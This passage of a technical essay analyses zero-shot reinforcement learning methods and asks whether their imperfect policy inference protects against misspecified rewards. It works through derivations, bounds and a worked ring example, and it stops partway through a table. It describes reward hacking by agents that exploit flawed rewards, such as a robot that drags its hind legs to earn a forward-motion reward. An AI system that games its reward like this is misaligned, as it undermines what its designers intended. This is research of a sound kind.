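# Does imperfect policy inference in zero-shot reinforcement learning protect against misspecified rewards?

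## How a zero-shot agent turns a reward into a policy

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent first learns about an environment without any reward, then produces a policy for whatever reward function a user supplies, with no further learning or planning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer chooses a reward function first and the agent trains on it, so a new reward means training again. Researchers also call zero-shot agents behavioural foundation models, because one pretrained model holds a large family of policies and selects one when it receives a reward, a goal or a demonstration. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions humanoid locomotion as one area where the approach has shown promise.

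A zero-shot agent's policy is usually not the best one for the reward it was given. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) compared eleven methods, and the strongest averaged 81% of the score of a conventional algorithm trained on the same data with the reward included. Researchers treat this shortfall as a defect, which it is if the reward is right. But reward functions are often wrong, and an agent that pursues a wrong reward less effectively might do less damage. Whether that happens, and whether better methods would remove the benefit, depends on how the agent turns a reward into a policy.

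### Returns and the successor measure

Reinforcement learning describes an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function $r$ gives each state a number, which the agent receives when it enters that state.

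The return is the sum of all rewards the agent collects, with a reward $t$ steps away weighted by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10. The Q-function $Q_r^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. An optimal policy for $r$ has the highest possible expected return from every state. A policy is optimal if, in every state, it picks the action that has the highest value under its own Q-function. Both of the optimality theorems below rely on this test.

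The successor measure is the discounted amount of time that a policy will spend in each future state:

$$M^\pi(s,a,s') = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s, a, \pi).$$

Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy that walks into a hallway on the first step, into the kitchen on the second, and stays there. The hallway gets 1 unit of discounted time and the kitchen gets $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. If the hallway pays 2 and the kitchen pays 1, the return is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 9 = 11$. If the kitchen pays $-1$ instead, the return is $-7$, and nobody has to run the policy again to find out. In general,

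$$Q_r^\pi = M^\pi r,$$

where $M^\pi$ is a matrix and $r$ a vector with one entry per state. The matrix contains everything about how the environment behaves under the policy, and the vector contains everything about the task.

This identity scores a given policy. It doesn't find the best one, because $M^\pi$ belongs to a particular policy and the best policy changes with the reward. As Touati and colleagues remark, one could in principle list every possible reward up to some precision and learn a policy for each in advance, but this is impractical. The two main families of methods, successor features and forward-backward representations, instead label each policy with a task vector $z$ of perhaps 50 or 100 numbers and use a simple formula to convert a reward into a $z$. This conversion is called policy inference, and it is the only point at which the user's reward enters the system.

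### Successor features

This method starts from a feature map $\varphi$, which describes each state by $d$ numbers. For a walking robot, these could include forward speed and torso height, though a neural network usually learns the features. Touati and colleagues tried ten kinds of feature, including the output of a random network, the compressed codes of an autoencoder, and Laplacian eigenfunctions, which are functions that change slowly along the paths an agent can travel.

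Pretraining then uses made-up tasks. The algorithm draws a vector $z$ at random, treats $\varphi(s)^\top z$ as the reward, and trains a policy $\pi_z$ for it. Alongside the policy it learns the successor features, the expected discounted sum of each feature that the policy will meet:

$$\psi(s,a,z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \varphi(s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s, a, \pi_z\Big].$$

A made-up reward is a weighted sum of features, so its expected return is the same weighted sum of successor features, $\psi(s,a,z)^\top z$. The policy picks the action with the largest expected return. The algorithm learns $\psi$ from logged transitions. In each transition, the successor features at the current state must equal the features of the next state plus $\gamma$ times the successor features at that next state, and each training step reduces the mismatch between the two sides.

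At test time a user supplies a reward $r$, as a formula or as a set of states with reward labels. (Touati and colleagues used 10,000 labelled samples for most tasks.) The agent fits the reward to the features by least squares,

$$z_r = \arg\min_z \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\big[(r(s) - \varphi(s)^\top z)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_\rho[\varphi\varphi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[\varphi r],$$

and runs $\pi_{z_r}$. Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the data, which means that common states dominate the fit.

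The first optimality theorem covers the case where the fit is perfect. If the features, their successor features and the policies are as defined above, and $r(s) = \varphi(s)^\top w$ for some fixed $w$ and every state $s$, then $z_r = w$ and $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal for $r$. Regression recovers $w$ exactly, provided no feature is redundant. Since $\varphi^\top w = r$, $\psi(s,a,w)^\top w$ is the expected discounted sum of $r$ under $\pi_w$, which is the Q-function of $\pi_w$ for $r$. By construction, $\pi_w$ picks the action that maximises its own Q-function, so it is optimal.

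### Forward-backward representations

Successor features depend on someone choosing good features, or a good criterion for learning them. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed that choice by approximating the successor measure itself. They look for two functions, a forward map $F$ and a backward map $B$, whose inner product gives the long-run traffic from one state to another:

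$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(ds').$$

$F$ describes what follows from the agent's current situation under policy $\pi_z$, and $B$ describes the ways to reach a state $s'$. A large inner product between them means the policy will spend a lot of time at $s'$ when it starts from $s$.

Put this into $Q = Mr$ and the sum over future states separates from everything else:

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}[r(s')B(s')].$$

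The expectation on the right, denoted $z_r$, depends on the reward and $B$ but not on the policy. It is the average of $B$ over the data, with each state weighted by its reward, and the agent can compute it from reward samples in one pass. Each policy in the family acts greedily with respect to its own vector $z$: $\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

By the second optimality theorem, if the factorisation is exact for every $z$, then the policy $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal for any bounded reward $r$. Setting $z = z_r$ in the equation above shows that the Q-function of $\pi_{z_r}$ for the reward $r$ is $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. The policy $\pi_{z_r}$ maximises this same quantity at each step, so it is greedy with respect to its own Q-function, as the test requires.

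Training needs no reward here either. The algorithm takes a logged transition, an unrelated state from the same data and a random $z$, and adjusts $F$ and $B$ to better satisfy a consistency condition on the successor measure, similar to the one for $\psi$. A penalty keeps $\mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^\top]$ close to the identity matrix, because otherwise $F$ could grow and $B$ shrink without changing their product.

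Some tasks don't need reward samples. To make the agent reach a known state $g$, the user can set $z = B(g)$. To make it avoid certain other states on the way, Touati and Ollivier subtract a multiple of $B$ at each forbidden state, so the goal and the penalties must share the same $d$ numbers. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to the inputs of the two maps to separate their roles. Noise in the input to $B$ led the agent to misidentify its task, and noise in the input to $F$ and the policy led it to misidentify its state.

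*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that rebuild an action's value from parts, as both methods above do, from methods that learn to map an encoded reward directly to values. Functional Reward Encoding, one of the direct methods, turns sampled states and rewards into a vector with a transformer instead of regression. A short vector still has to represent a whole reward function, so some information is lost, but the loss is no longer simply the residual of a least-squares fit.

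### What a finite vector can express

The second theorem covers any reward, unlike the first, mostly because it assumes an exact factorisation. Such a factorisation exists in a finite environment if $d$ is larger than the number of state-action pairs, but in a continuous environment it generally takes infinitely many dimensions. For a finite $d$, the guarantee covers only rewards in the linear span of $B$, which are weighted sums of its $d$ components. Touati and colleagues conclude that both methods are exactly optimal only for a $d$-dimensional family of rewards. They also show that $F$ gives the successor features of a rescaled $B$, so the two methods can be described in the same terms after training.

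For the rest, it helps to give names to the two pieces of a reward. The inferred reward is the part that the features can express,

$$\hat r(s) = \varphi(s)^\top z_r,$$

with the rescaled $B$ in the place of $\varphi$ for a forward-backward model. The remainder, $r - \hat r$, is the projection error. The selected policy is the one that pretraining prepared for $\hat r$, and the remainder has no influence on it whatever. Touati and Ollivier put it bluntly: their method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. It follows that two rewards which differ only by something uncorrelated with the features lead to the same task vector, and so to the same behaviour.

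The parts of a reward that end up in the remainder may depend on the low-rank approximation of the successor measure or on the regression. Touati and Ollivier expected their method to favour rewards that vary smoothly over long distances and to blur local detail, because a low-rank approximation first keeps the slow, long-range patterns of movement. In their experiments, a small $d$ did blur rewards in space. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, point to the regression instead. If high-reward states are rare in the data, least squares fits them badly while fitting the many ordinary states well, and it can even infer a high reward for low-reward states.

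A reward outside the span of the features does not always make the policy worse. Touati and colleagues note that on a ring of $n$ states, where the agent steps left or right, two features, the sine and cosine of position, are enough for optimal policies to reach any state. On a large ring, no linear combination of these features closely approximates a reward of 1 at a single state and 0 elsewhere. The inferred reward is a broad hump, but it peaks at the right state, which is enough for this task. So the size of the projection error is a poor guide to how much worse the policy will be. Imperfect training of $F$, $B$ or $\psi$ adds further errors.

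### When the supplied reward is wrong

So far, we have measured the agent against the reward it receives, which we will call the supplied reward. The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) explains how the two can differ. A designer writes a reward that leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, but the agent then meets other situations, such as a new kind of terrain. The paper therefore treats the supplied reward as only an observation about what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the situations the designer was thinking of. The least-squares step and the formula $z_r = \mathbb{E}[rB]$ instead take the supplied reward literally, to the extent that they can represent it.

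*ROOT* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, gives a simple example of an exploited reward. Someone tells a four-legged robot to trot forward and rewards it for forward motion. Instead of trotting, the robot may learn to earn a high reward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising an imperfect proxy (the paper's word for the supplied reward) leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if its expected return can never rise while the expected true return falls. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimising a proxy should raise the true reward at first and lower it once the correlation between the two breaks down. This is the Goodhart effect, named after the economist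 Charles Goodhart, whose principle in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

If the true reward rises and then falls as an agent optimizes the supplied reward, an agent that stops early could do better than one that optimizes fully. A zero-shot agent in a sense stops early, because it scores lower on the supplied reward than a policy trained for that reward would. The difference between the two scores is the performance gap.

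The protection claim is that errors in policy inference limit how far a zero-shot agent exploits a wrong reward, so it gets a higher true return than an agent trained fully on the same reward. The removal claim is that better zero-shot methods remove this limit by closing the performance gap.

Imperfect inference may remove a mistake in the reward, but it may also remove a correction. Suppose the robot's supplied reward has a bug that gives a large bonus for one odd posture. Features that blur local detail may flatten the bonus until it no longer affects the policy, while a fully trained agent would find the posture and hold it. Now suppose the designer foresaw the dragging legs and added a small term for moving diagonal pairs of legs together. If the features capture speed well and leg timing badly, inference discards the correction and keeps the incentive to drag the legs, so the zero-shot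 agent does that where a fully trained one would trot. The projection error comes from features learned before there was any task, so there is no general reason for it to cancel a mistake the designer failed to foresee. The protection claim therefore needs evidence or an argument about which errors are typical.

The removal claim matters because most researchers in the field are trying to close the gap. For example, BLS, a method from Tu and colleagues, starts from the least-squares task vector and adjusts it by gradient descent. The adjustment widens the margin in inferred reward between states that the supplied reward rates above some threshold and states that it rates below, while a penalty keeps the result near the least-squares fit. The policy then follows the supplied reward's ranking of states more closely, which is an improvement if the ranking is right but steers the agent more firmly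 towards any states that are at the top by mistake.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would measure the true return of a zero-shot agent and a conventionally trained agent in the same environment, each with the true reward and with the same wrong reward. If the protection claim is right, the trained agent should do better than the zero-shot agent with the true reward and worse with the wrong one. Repeating the comparison with weaker and stronger zero-shot methods would test the removal claim, by showing whether the zero-shot agent's advantage under the wrong reward shrinks as the performance gap under the true reward closes. No published study appears to have done this.

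Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this question in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. They used preference data, in which an annotator compares two short stretches of behaviour and says which is better. As a baseline, they fitted a reward function to these preferences with the standard Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the annotator is more likely to prefer the stretch with the higher total reward. They then gave the fitted reward to a forward-backward agent. When the tasks were to make a simulated two-legged walker run or flip, the agent's return was substantially lower than when it received the true reward, so policy inference did not fully protect it from a wrong reward.

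That comparison tests only the zero-shot agent. An agent trained fully on the fitted reward might have done worse, in which case the protection claim would be right, or it might have done better. Yang and colleagues call the result reward over-optimisation, which seems too strong a label for what they plot. The fitted rewards bunch towards the middle of the range and miss the structure of the true ones, so they are a weak guide to the task from the outset. This loss of information alone could explain the drop in return, without true reward first rising and then falling.

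*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports a result that looks more like protection: a simulated humanoid given deliberately vague rewards for tasks such as running moved much as a person would. According to the paper, a traditional algorithm would probably have scored well on the same rewards with unnatural behaviour. But the paper tentatively attributes the good running form to the recorded motions used to train the model, because most of the running motions among them look like that. The model's designers introduced this bias towards human movement deliberately, and it could still work if policy inference were exact, so the result is little evidence about whether inference errors protect against misspecified rewards.

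## What theory says about policy inference under a wrong reward

Four problems can keep a zero-shot agent from finding the best policy for the reward it is given, and each would block different exploits. The agent's features may be unable to express the whole reward. It may estimate the task vector from too few reward labels. The networks that approximate the successor measure and the policies contain errors. The pretraining data may also lack some states.

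A better method need not reduce all four errors. Di Ventura and colleagues computed the exact errors of several methods in a 104-cell grid of four connected rooms. As they added features, the projection error of successor features fell to zero, but the error in learning the successor features grew, and the total error remained comparable.

### What each error could block

Projection error shrinks isolated bonuses the most. Suppose an environment has $n$ states, the model has $d$ features, and a bug adds a bonus at one state. Least squares keeps only a fraction of the bonus at that state, and this fraction averages $d/n$ across all states because the diagonal entries of a projection onto $d$ dimensions add up to $d$. With 10,000 states and 100 features, a bonus of 5 shrinks on average to 0.05, which is negligible next to ordinary rewards of around 1. A bonus of 1,000 shrinks on average to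 10, which may be enough to attract the agent. A mistake that covers many states, such as a reward for speed alone, can pass through the projection unchanged.

Blurring can hide an intended reward as easily as a mistaken one. Touati and Ollivier gave forward-backward agents a reward at exactly one cell of a four-room maze. With 25 dimensions, the agent often stopped right next to that cell, where it earned nothing. With 75 dimensions, the values were much less blurred. If the reward in that cell had been a mistake, the same blurring would often have kept the agent from collecting it.

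A shortage of reward labels has a more erratic effect. Suppose a bug in the reward affects a state that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the data, and the agent receives 10,000 labels. The sample misses that state about 90% of the time, and the bug has no effect on the task vector. In most of the remaining cases the state appears once, so it makes up 1 in 10,000 of the sample, ten times its proper weight. Sampling noise therefore hides a rare bug in most runs and exaggerates it in the others. It does the same to a rare state that the designer wants the agent to reach. It also can't hide a mistake that affects common states.

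Noise in the task vector doesn't make the agent cautious either. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) proves that the best response to a task vector, even a noisy one, is to follow the optimal policy for the average of all the rewards that could have produced it. If the agent can reach the maximum of this average reward, it goes straight there and stays.

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella et al., 2025) avoids the need for a large labelled sample by having the agent collect its own reward labels as it acts in the environment. The agent tracks its uncertainty about the reward and chooses task vectors optimistically within that uncertainty. It can identify and optimise a new reward in a handful of episodes. Because the agent seeks out high rewards, it would presumably also find those assigned by mistake, provided its features can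 express them.

Errors in the learned successor measure and the policy network matter most when an exploit needs precise control. To hold an odd posture, a robot has to get into it and keep its balance, and an agent with a slightly wrong forward map may fall over first. An exploit that takes no skill, such as lying still to avoid an energy penalty, would probably still work. These errors also cause failures unrelated to the reward. The agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it favours actions whose values the model overestimates, particularly those rare in the data. It may then score badly on both the supplied and the true reward.

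Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, ask whether a low-rank model can capture every optimal policy in practice. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of only the policy that produced the data. The agent picks the action that would be best if it then returned to that policy. It would undervalue an exploit that yields reward only after a long series of unusual moves, because the data policy would rarely complete the series. Yet one-step FB improved zero-shot performance by 24% on average in their experiments. A method can therefore do better on the rewards it receives and still be poor at finding some exploits, which complicates the claim that better methods remove the protection against misspecified rewards.

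The last source of error is missing data. A reward bug at a state that never appears in the data can't affect the task vector, because the regression doesn't include that state. An agent that trained on the reward while exploring the environment might find the bug. But a conventional agent trained on the same logged data wouldn't find it either, so this protection doesn't come from policy inference. Missing data can also remove useful penalties. If no recorded trajectory goes near a staircase, a penalty for falling down the stairs has no effect on $z_r$, and the agent infers the reward there by extrapolating from other places.

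The sample of states used to infer the task also affects which parts of a wrong reward remain in the inferred reward. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, use the standard method of inferring the task from a dataset of states labelled with rewards. Unless the features can express the reward exactly, two agents with the same features and the same wrong reward can infer different rewards from different datasets.

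### Guarantees under the supplied reward

Existing theory limits how much these errors can cost. Touati and Ollivier consider a forward-backward model that misplaces at most $\varepsilon$ units of discounted time. More precisely, for the policy $\pi_{z_r}$ and every starting state and action, the difference between $F^\top B$ and the density of the successor measure has an average size of at most $\varepsilon$ over the data. The return of $\pi_{z_r}$ for the reward $r$ is then within

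$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\,\|r\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

of the optimum, where $\|r\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute reward at any state. They also prove that an approximate task vector still leads to an approximately optimal policy.

In practice, the guarantee requires a very accurate model. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted time a policy spends across future states totals 100 units. The returns of two policies can never differ by more than $2\|r\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only if the model misplaces less than two-thirds of one of those units.

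Tu and colleagues prove a bound that separates the error in the reward from its effect on behaviour. Let $\pi_r$ be optimal for the supplied reward and $\pi_{\hat r}$ optimal for the inferred reward. Write $\Delta r = \hat r - r$ for the error in the reward and $\Delta M$ for the successor measure of $\pi_{\hat r}$ minus that of $\pi_r$. The supplied return that the agent gives up satisfies

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r,\hat r) = V_r^{\pi_r} - V_r^{\pi_{\hat r}} \le \|\Delta M\|_1 \cdot \|\Delta r\|_\infty,$$

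where $V_r^\pi$ is the expected return of $\pi$ for the reward $r$. The first factor adds up the differences in discounted time over all states, and the second is the largest reward error at any state.

A short argument shows why the bound holds. Returns are linear in the reward, so

$$V_r^{\pi_r} - V_r^{\pi_{\hat r}} = -\Delta M\, r = \Delta M\,\Delta r - \Delta M\,\hat r.$$

The quantity $\Delta M\,\hat r$ is the amount by which $\pi_{\hat r}$ beats $\pi_r$ on the inferred reward. It can't be negative, because $\pi_{\hat r}$ is optimal for that reward, so dropping it leaves an upper bound. The argument assumes that the agent follows an exactly optimal policy for $\hat r$, so the bound accounts for errors in inferring the reward but not for errors in training the policy network.

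The loss is zero if the inferred reward is exact. It is also zero if the two policies spend the same amount of time in each state, however wrong the inferred reward is. $\|\Delta M\|_1$ is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, since each policy's discounted time across all states sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting this maximum bounds the loss by $2\|\Delta r\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, which is the reward term in Di Ventura and colleagues' bound for successor features.

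All these results measure loss under the supplied reward, so they don't determine the true return. Suppose a four-legged robot earns a return of 100 under the supplied reward by dragging its hind legs and 99 by trotting. A guarantee that the agent comes within 1 of the optimum allows either gait. A weak guarantee isn't evidence of protection either, because an upper bound on the loss doesn't show that the agent loses anything.

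The true returns of $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\hat r}$ can differ by at most $\|\Delta M\|_1$ times the largest true reward. If a better inference method makes $\Delta M$ small, as Tu and colleagues designed theirs to do, the zero-shot agent performs almost the same on the true reward as a fully trained one. Such a method can therefore offer little protection against a misspecified reward, because any protection has to come from a difference in behaviour.

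### When inference brings the reward closer to the truth

The bound from Tu and colleagues holds for any pair of rewards, so we can replace $r$ with the true reward $r^*$. The zero-shot agent then loses at most $2\|\hat r - r^*\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ in true return, and a fully trained agent loses at most $2\|r - r^*\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. The zero-shot agent's bound is smaller when the inferred reward $\hat r$ is closer to $r^*$ than the supplied reward $r$ is. None of these papers establishes when that happens, so the algebra that follows is our own. It measures distance by mean squared error over the data, which is what the regression minimises.

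Write the supplied reward as $r = r^* + e$, where $e$ is the mistake, and let $\Pi$ be the least-squares projection onto the span of the features. The inferred reward is $\hat r = \Pi r = \Pi r^* + \Pi e$, so

$$\hat r - r^* = \Pi e - (r^* - \Pi r^*).$$

The inferred reward therefore contains the part of the mistake that the features can express, and it lacks the part of the true reward that they can't. These two parts are orthogonal, meaning that they are uncorrelated over the data, so their squared sizes add:

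$$\|\hat r - r^*\|^2 = \|\Pi e\|^2 + \|(I-\Pi)r^*\|^2.$$

Here $\|f\|^2$ is the average of $f(s)^2$ over the data, and $I-\Pi$ picks out whatever lies outside the features. The supplied reward differs from the true reward by $e$, which splits in the same way:

$$\|r - r^*\|^2 = \|\Pi e\|^2 + \|(I-\Pi)e\|^2.$$

The term $\|\Pi e\|^2$ appears in both lines and cancels in the comparison. So the inferred reward is closer to the true one exactly when

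$$\|(I-\Pi)r^*\| < \|(I-\Pi)e\|.$$

In other words, inference must discard more of the mistake than of the true reward.

This condition is hard to satisfy when the mistake is small. If the mistake is a tenth of the size of the true reward, its squared size is a hundredth of the true reward's. Even if the features miss the mistake entirely, inference helps only if they miss less than 1% of the true reward's squared size. If they miss the same share of both, inference helps only when the mistake is larger than the true reward. Inference is more likely to help when a rare bug adds a large reward. For example, a bonus of 50 at states that make up 1 in 10,000 of the data has a squared size of 0.25. If the true reward has a squared size of 1, inference can bring the reward closer to the true one as long as the features miss less than a quarter of the true reward's squared size.

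A reward closer to the true one doesn't guarantee a better policy, though. For example, an agent might be able to go straight to any of three states, A, B and C, and stay there. If the states are equally common in the data and the features describe A and C identically, least squares gives A and C the average of their two rewards. The table shows the effect of two different mistakes in C's reward.

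| | A | B | C | State with the highest reward | True reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exaggerated penalty** | | | | | |
| True reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | A | 2 |
| Supplied reward | 2 | 1 | −10 | A | 2 |
| Inferred reward | −4 | 1 | −4 | B | 1 |
| **Undeserved bonus** | | | | | |
| True reward | −4 | 1 | 0 | B | 1 |
| Supplied reward | −4 | 1 | 2 | C | 0 |
| Inferred reward | −1 | 1 | −1 | B | 1 |

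With the exaggerated penalty, inference reduces the total squared error from 100 to 52 but makes the policy worse. The penalty was harmless because the agent had no reason to visit C anyway, but averaging spreads it to A. With the undeserved bonus, inference raises the total squared error from 4 to 10, but the zero-shot agent avoids the mistake that the fully trained agent makes. Mean squared error weights each state by how common it is, whereas a policy depends on which differences between states are worth acting on.

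### Which rewards the features favour

Whether inference helps depends on what usually falls outside the features. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier asks which distribution of tasks would justify the standard practice of projecting a reward and following the optimal policy for the projection. One answer is white noise, where the rewards at different states are independent. The features then provide no information about the part of the reward outside them, so the best guess for that part is zero. If true rewards and mistakes were both white noise, a model with $d$ features and $n$ states would miss an expected share of $1-d/n$ of each, and inference would tend to help only when the mistake was larger than the true reward. Inference would tend to protect against smaller mistakes only if the features captured them less well than they captured true rewards.

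Ollivier also analyses a prior under which neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards. The framework assumes that the user specifies the reward exactly, so the prior only fills in what the task vector leaves undetermined. Although the agent expects smooth rewards, it has no reason to doubt a sudden spike that has already affected the vector.

Ollivier considers making agents more careful by adding a penalty to the training objective for variation in return among the rewards that share a task vector. Under the white-noise prior, this encourages a policy to spread its time over more states instead of concentrating it on one. The penalty would be a deliberate safeguard, not a side effect of imperfect inference.

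A companion paper, *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025), studies agents that are penalized for departing from a reference policy, typically the one that collected the data. When the penalty is large, the same features are best on average for three kinds of task: reaching a random goal, dense random rewards and a few rewards scattered at random. These features are the reward functions for which the choice of action matters most, relative to the size of the reward. Formally, they have the largest advantages for a given mean squared reward, where an action's advantage is its value minus the average value of the reference policy's actions in the same state.

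In a deterministic environment with $\gamma$ close to 1, these features capture long-range patterns in the reward. With $\gamma$ close to 0, they capture short-range patterns, because an agent that optimizes only the next step or two has to tell neighbouring states apart. Good features therefore tend to blur local detail only in long-horizon tasks. Ollivier suggests that forward-backward representations and Laplacian eigenfunctions performed well in earlier comparisons because, of the methods tested, they came closest to the optimal features.

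The same paper makes it possible to compare true returns directly, at least for agents that stay near the reference policy. Let $A_f$ be the advantages of the reference policy $\pi_0$ for a reward $f$, and let $T$ be the strength of the penalty. Ollivier proves that an agent acting on estimated advantages $\hat A$ earns, after the penalty,

$$G_f^{\pi_0} + \frac{1}{2T(1-\gamma)}\Big(\|A_f\|^2 - \|\hat A - A_f\|^2\Big),$$

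up to an error that shrinks as $1/T^2$, where $G_f^{\pi_0}$ is the return of the reference policy. The formula holds for any reward and any estimate. We can therefore put in the true reward for $f$ and let the agent act on advantages computed for a wrong one, a substitution that Ollivier does not make. An agent trained fully on the supplied reward then loses an amount proportional to $\|A_e\|^2$, and a zero-shot agent with exact successor features loses an amount proportional to $\|A_{\hat r - r^*}\|^2$.

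With the optimal features, the parts inside and outside the span are orthogonal in this measure as well. The earlier cancellation therefore works again, and to this order of approximation the zero-shot agent earns more true return exactly when

$$\|A_{(I-\Pi)r^*}\| < \|A_{(I-\Pi)e}\|.$$

This is the projection condition with each part of the reward weighted by its influence on the choice of action. Closeness in this sense does lead to a better policy. But the optimal features discard the rewards with the least influence on action, so the discarded part tends to matter little, whether it belongs to the mistake or to the true reward. Good features are therefore most likely to keep the mistakes that would strongly change the agent's behaviour. As $d$ grows, the largest possible influence of a discarded reward of a given size can only fall, which supports the claim that better methods remove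 whatever protection there was.

That argument applies only to agents that barely depart from the reference policy, and a robot that has learned to hold an odd posture for a bonus has departed far from it. Ollivier says it is unclear how far the approximation extends in practice. The paper also gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features, so existing agents use other features, which may discard rewards with much more influence.

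If the features are poorly chosen, the inferred reward can lose the intended goal but keep the error in the specified reward. Touati and colleagues note that successor features can fail even when the features describe the state sensibly, for example by its coordinates $(x, y)$. With only these two features, every inferred reward is linear in $x$ and $y$, so it is highest at an edge or corner of the room. The agent therefore can't represent a goal in the middle of the floor, but it can fully represent a mistaken incentive to move right.

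Features can also be too narrow. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* considers an environment where the agent can reach any state and stay there, with $\gamma$ close to 1. For white-noise or smooth random rewards, the best single feature is zero everywhere except at two states, and the agent goes to whichever of the two has the higher reward. A reward error anywhere else has no effect, but a mistaken bonus at one of these states counts in full. So even a feature that is optimal for its task distribution can pick up an isolated error. Ollivier recommends training on a mixture of dense and sparse rewards to avoid such narrow features, partly because a feature that is zero almost everywhere can't locate a sparse goal. However, features that can locate a goal anywhere can also locate an isolated mistaken bonus.

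Projection error isn't a permanent limit either, because it comes from encoding the reward linearly. Ollivier describes a scheme in which a rough first task vector selects the features for a second, finer one, and cites a proof that two such stages can in principle represent any relationship between rewards and task vectors. An agent that achieved this could encode every detail of the supplied reward, including its mistakes.

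## A worked calculation on a ring of eight states

The projection condition determines when inference makes the reward more accurate, but the true return depends on where the agent goes. We can work out both by hand in a small environment such as the ring from Touati and colleagues, where a sine and a cosine are enough for reaching any state. The wrong rewards and the calculations below are our own.

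### The set-up

Eight states, $s = 0$ to $7$, lie on a circle at angles $\theta = 2\pi s/8$. At each step the agent moves one state left, moves one state right or stays. (Touati and Ollivier's ring also allows staying.) All states are equally common in the data. The agent maximises its long-run average reward, so the rewards it collects on the way to a state don't matter, and the best policy is to walk to the state with the highest reward and stay there. The true reward is $\cos\theta$, which is 1 at $s=0$ and falls to $-1$ on the opposite side, at $s=4$.

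The zero-shot agent's three features are a constant, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. The constant lets the regression match the average reward and has no effect on the policy. We assume perfect pretraining, so the agent always reaches the peak of its inferred reward. We compare it with an exact optimiser, which always reaches the peak of the supplied reward.

The three features are uncorrelated over the data, so least squares can fit them one at a time. The weight on a feature is the average of reward times feature, divided by the average of the feature squared, which is 1 for the constant and ½ for the other two. If someone adds $h$ to the reward at a single state with angle $\theta_c$, the inferred reward changes by

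$$\frac{h}{8} + \frac{h}{4}\cos(\theta - \theta_c).$$

The spike becomes a hump with a height of $3h/8$.

### A mistaken bonus at one state

Suppose a bug adds 3 to the reward at $s=4$, the worst state on the ring. The supplied reward there is $-1+3=2$, which beats the 1 available at $s=0$. The exact optimiser therefore goes to $s=4$ and earns a true reward of $-1$ per step. For the zero-shot agent, the hump from the bonus partly cancels the cosine:

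$$\hat r = \cos\theta + 0.375 - 0.75\cos\theta = 0.375 + 0.25\cos\theta.$$

This still peaks at $s=0$, so the agent goes there and earns 1.

The protection depends on the height $h$ of the bonus. The inferred reward is $h/8 + (1-h/4)\cos\theta$, which peaks at $s=0$ as long as $h$ is below 4. The exact optimiser switches to $s=4$ once $h$ exceeds 2. So the zero-shot agent does better than the exact optimiser when $h$ is between 2 and 4, and equally badly when $h$ is above 4.

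The agent's destination switches without any gradual change beforehand. At $h=3.99$ the inferred reward is almost flat, but the agent still goes all the way to $s=0$, and at $h=4.01$ it goes all the way to $s=4$. Touati and Ollivier point out that a tiny change in reward can completely change which states an optimal policy visits, although it barely changes the return. This applies only to the return under the reward the agent is optimising, and on the ring the true reward drops from 1 to $-1$.

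We can add features in pairs to see what a better model does. The second harmonic is $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$, and the third is $\cos 3\theta$ and $\sin 3\theta$. Each harmonic $k$ adds $\frac{h}{4}\cos k(\theta-\theta_c)$ to the inferred bonus. The table gives the rewards for a bonus of 3, with the highest value in each row in bold.

| | $s=0$ | $s=1, 7$ | $s=2, 6$ | $s=3, 5$ | $s=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
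| True reward | **1** | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Supplied reward | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | **2** |
| Inferred, 3 features | **0.63** | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
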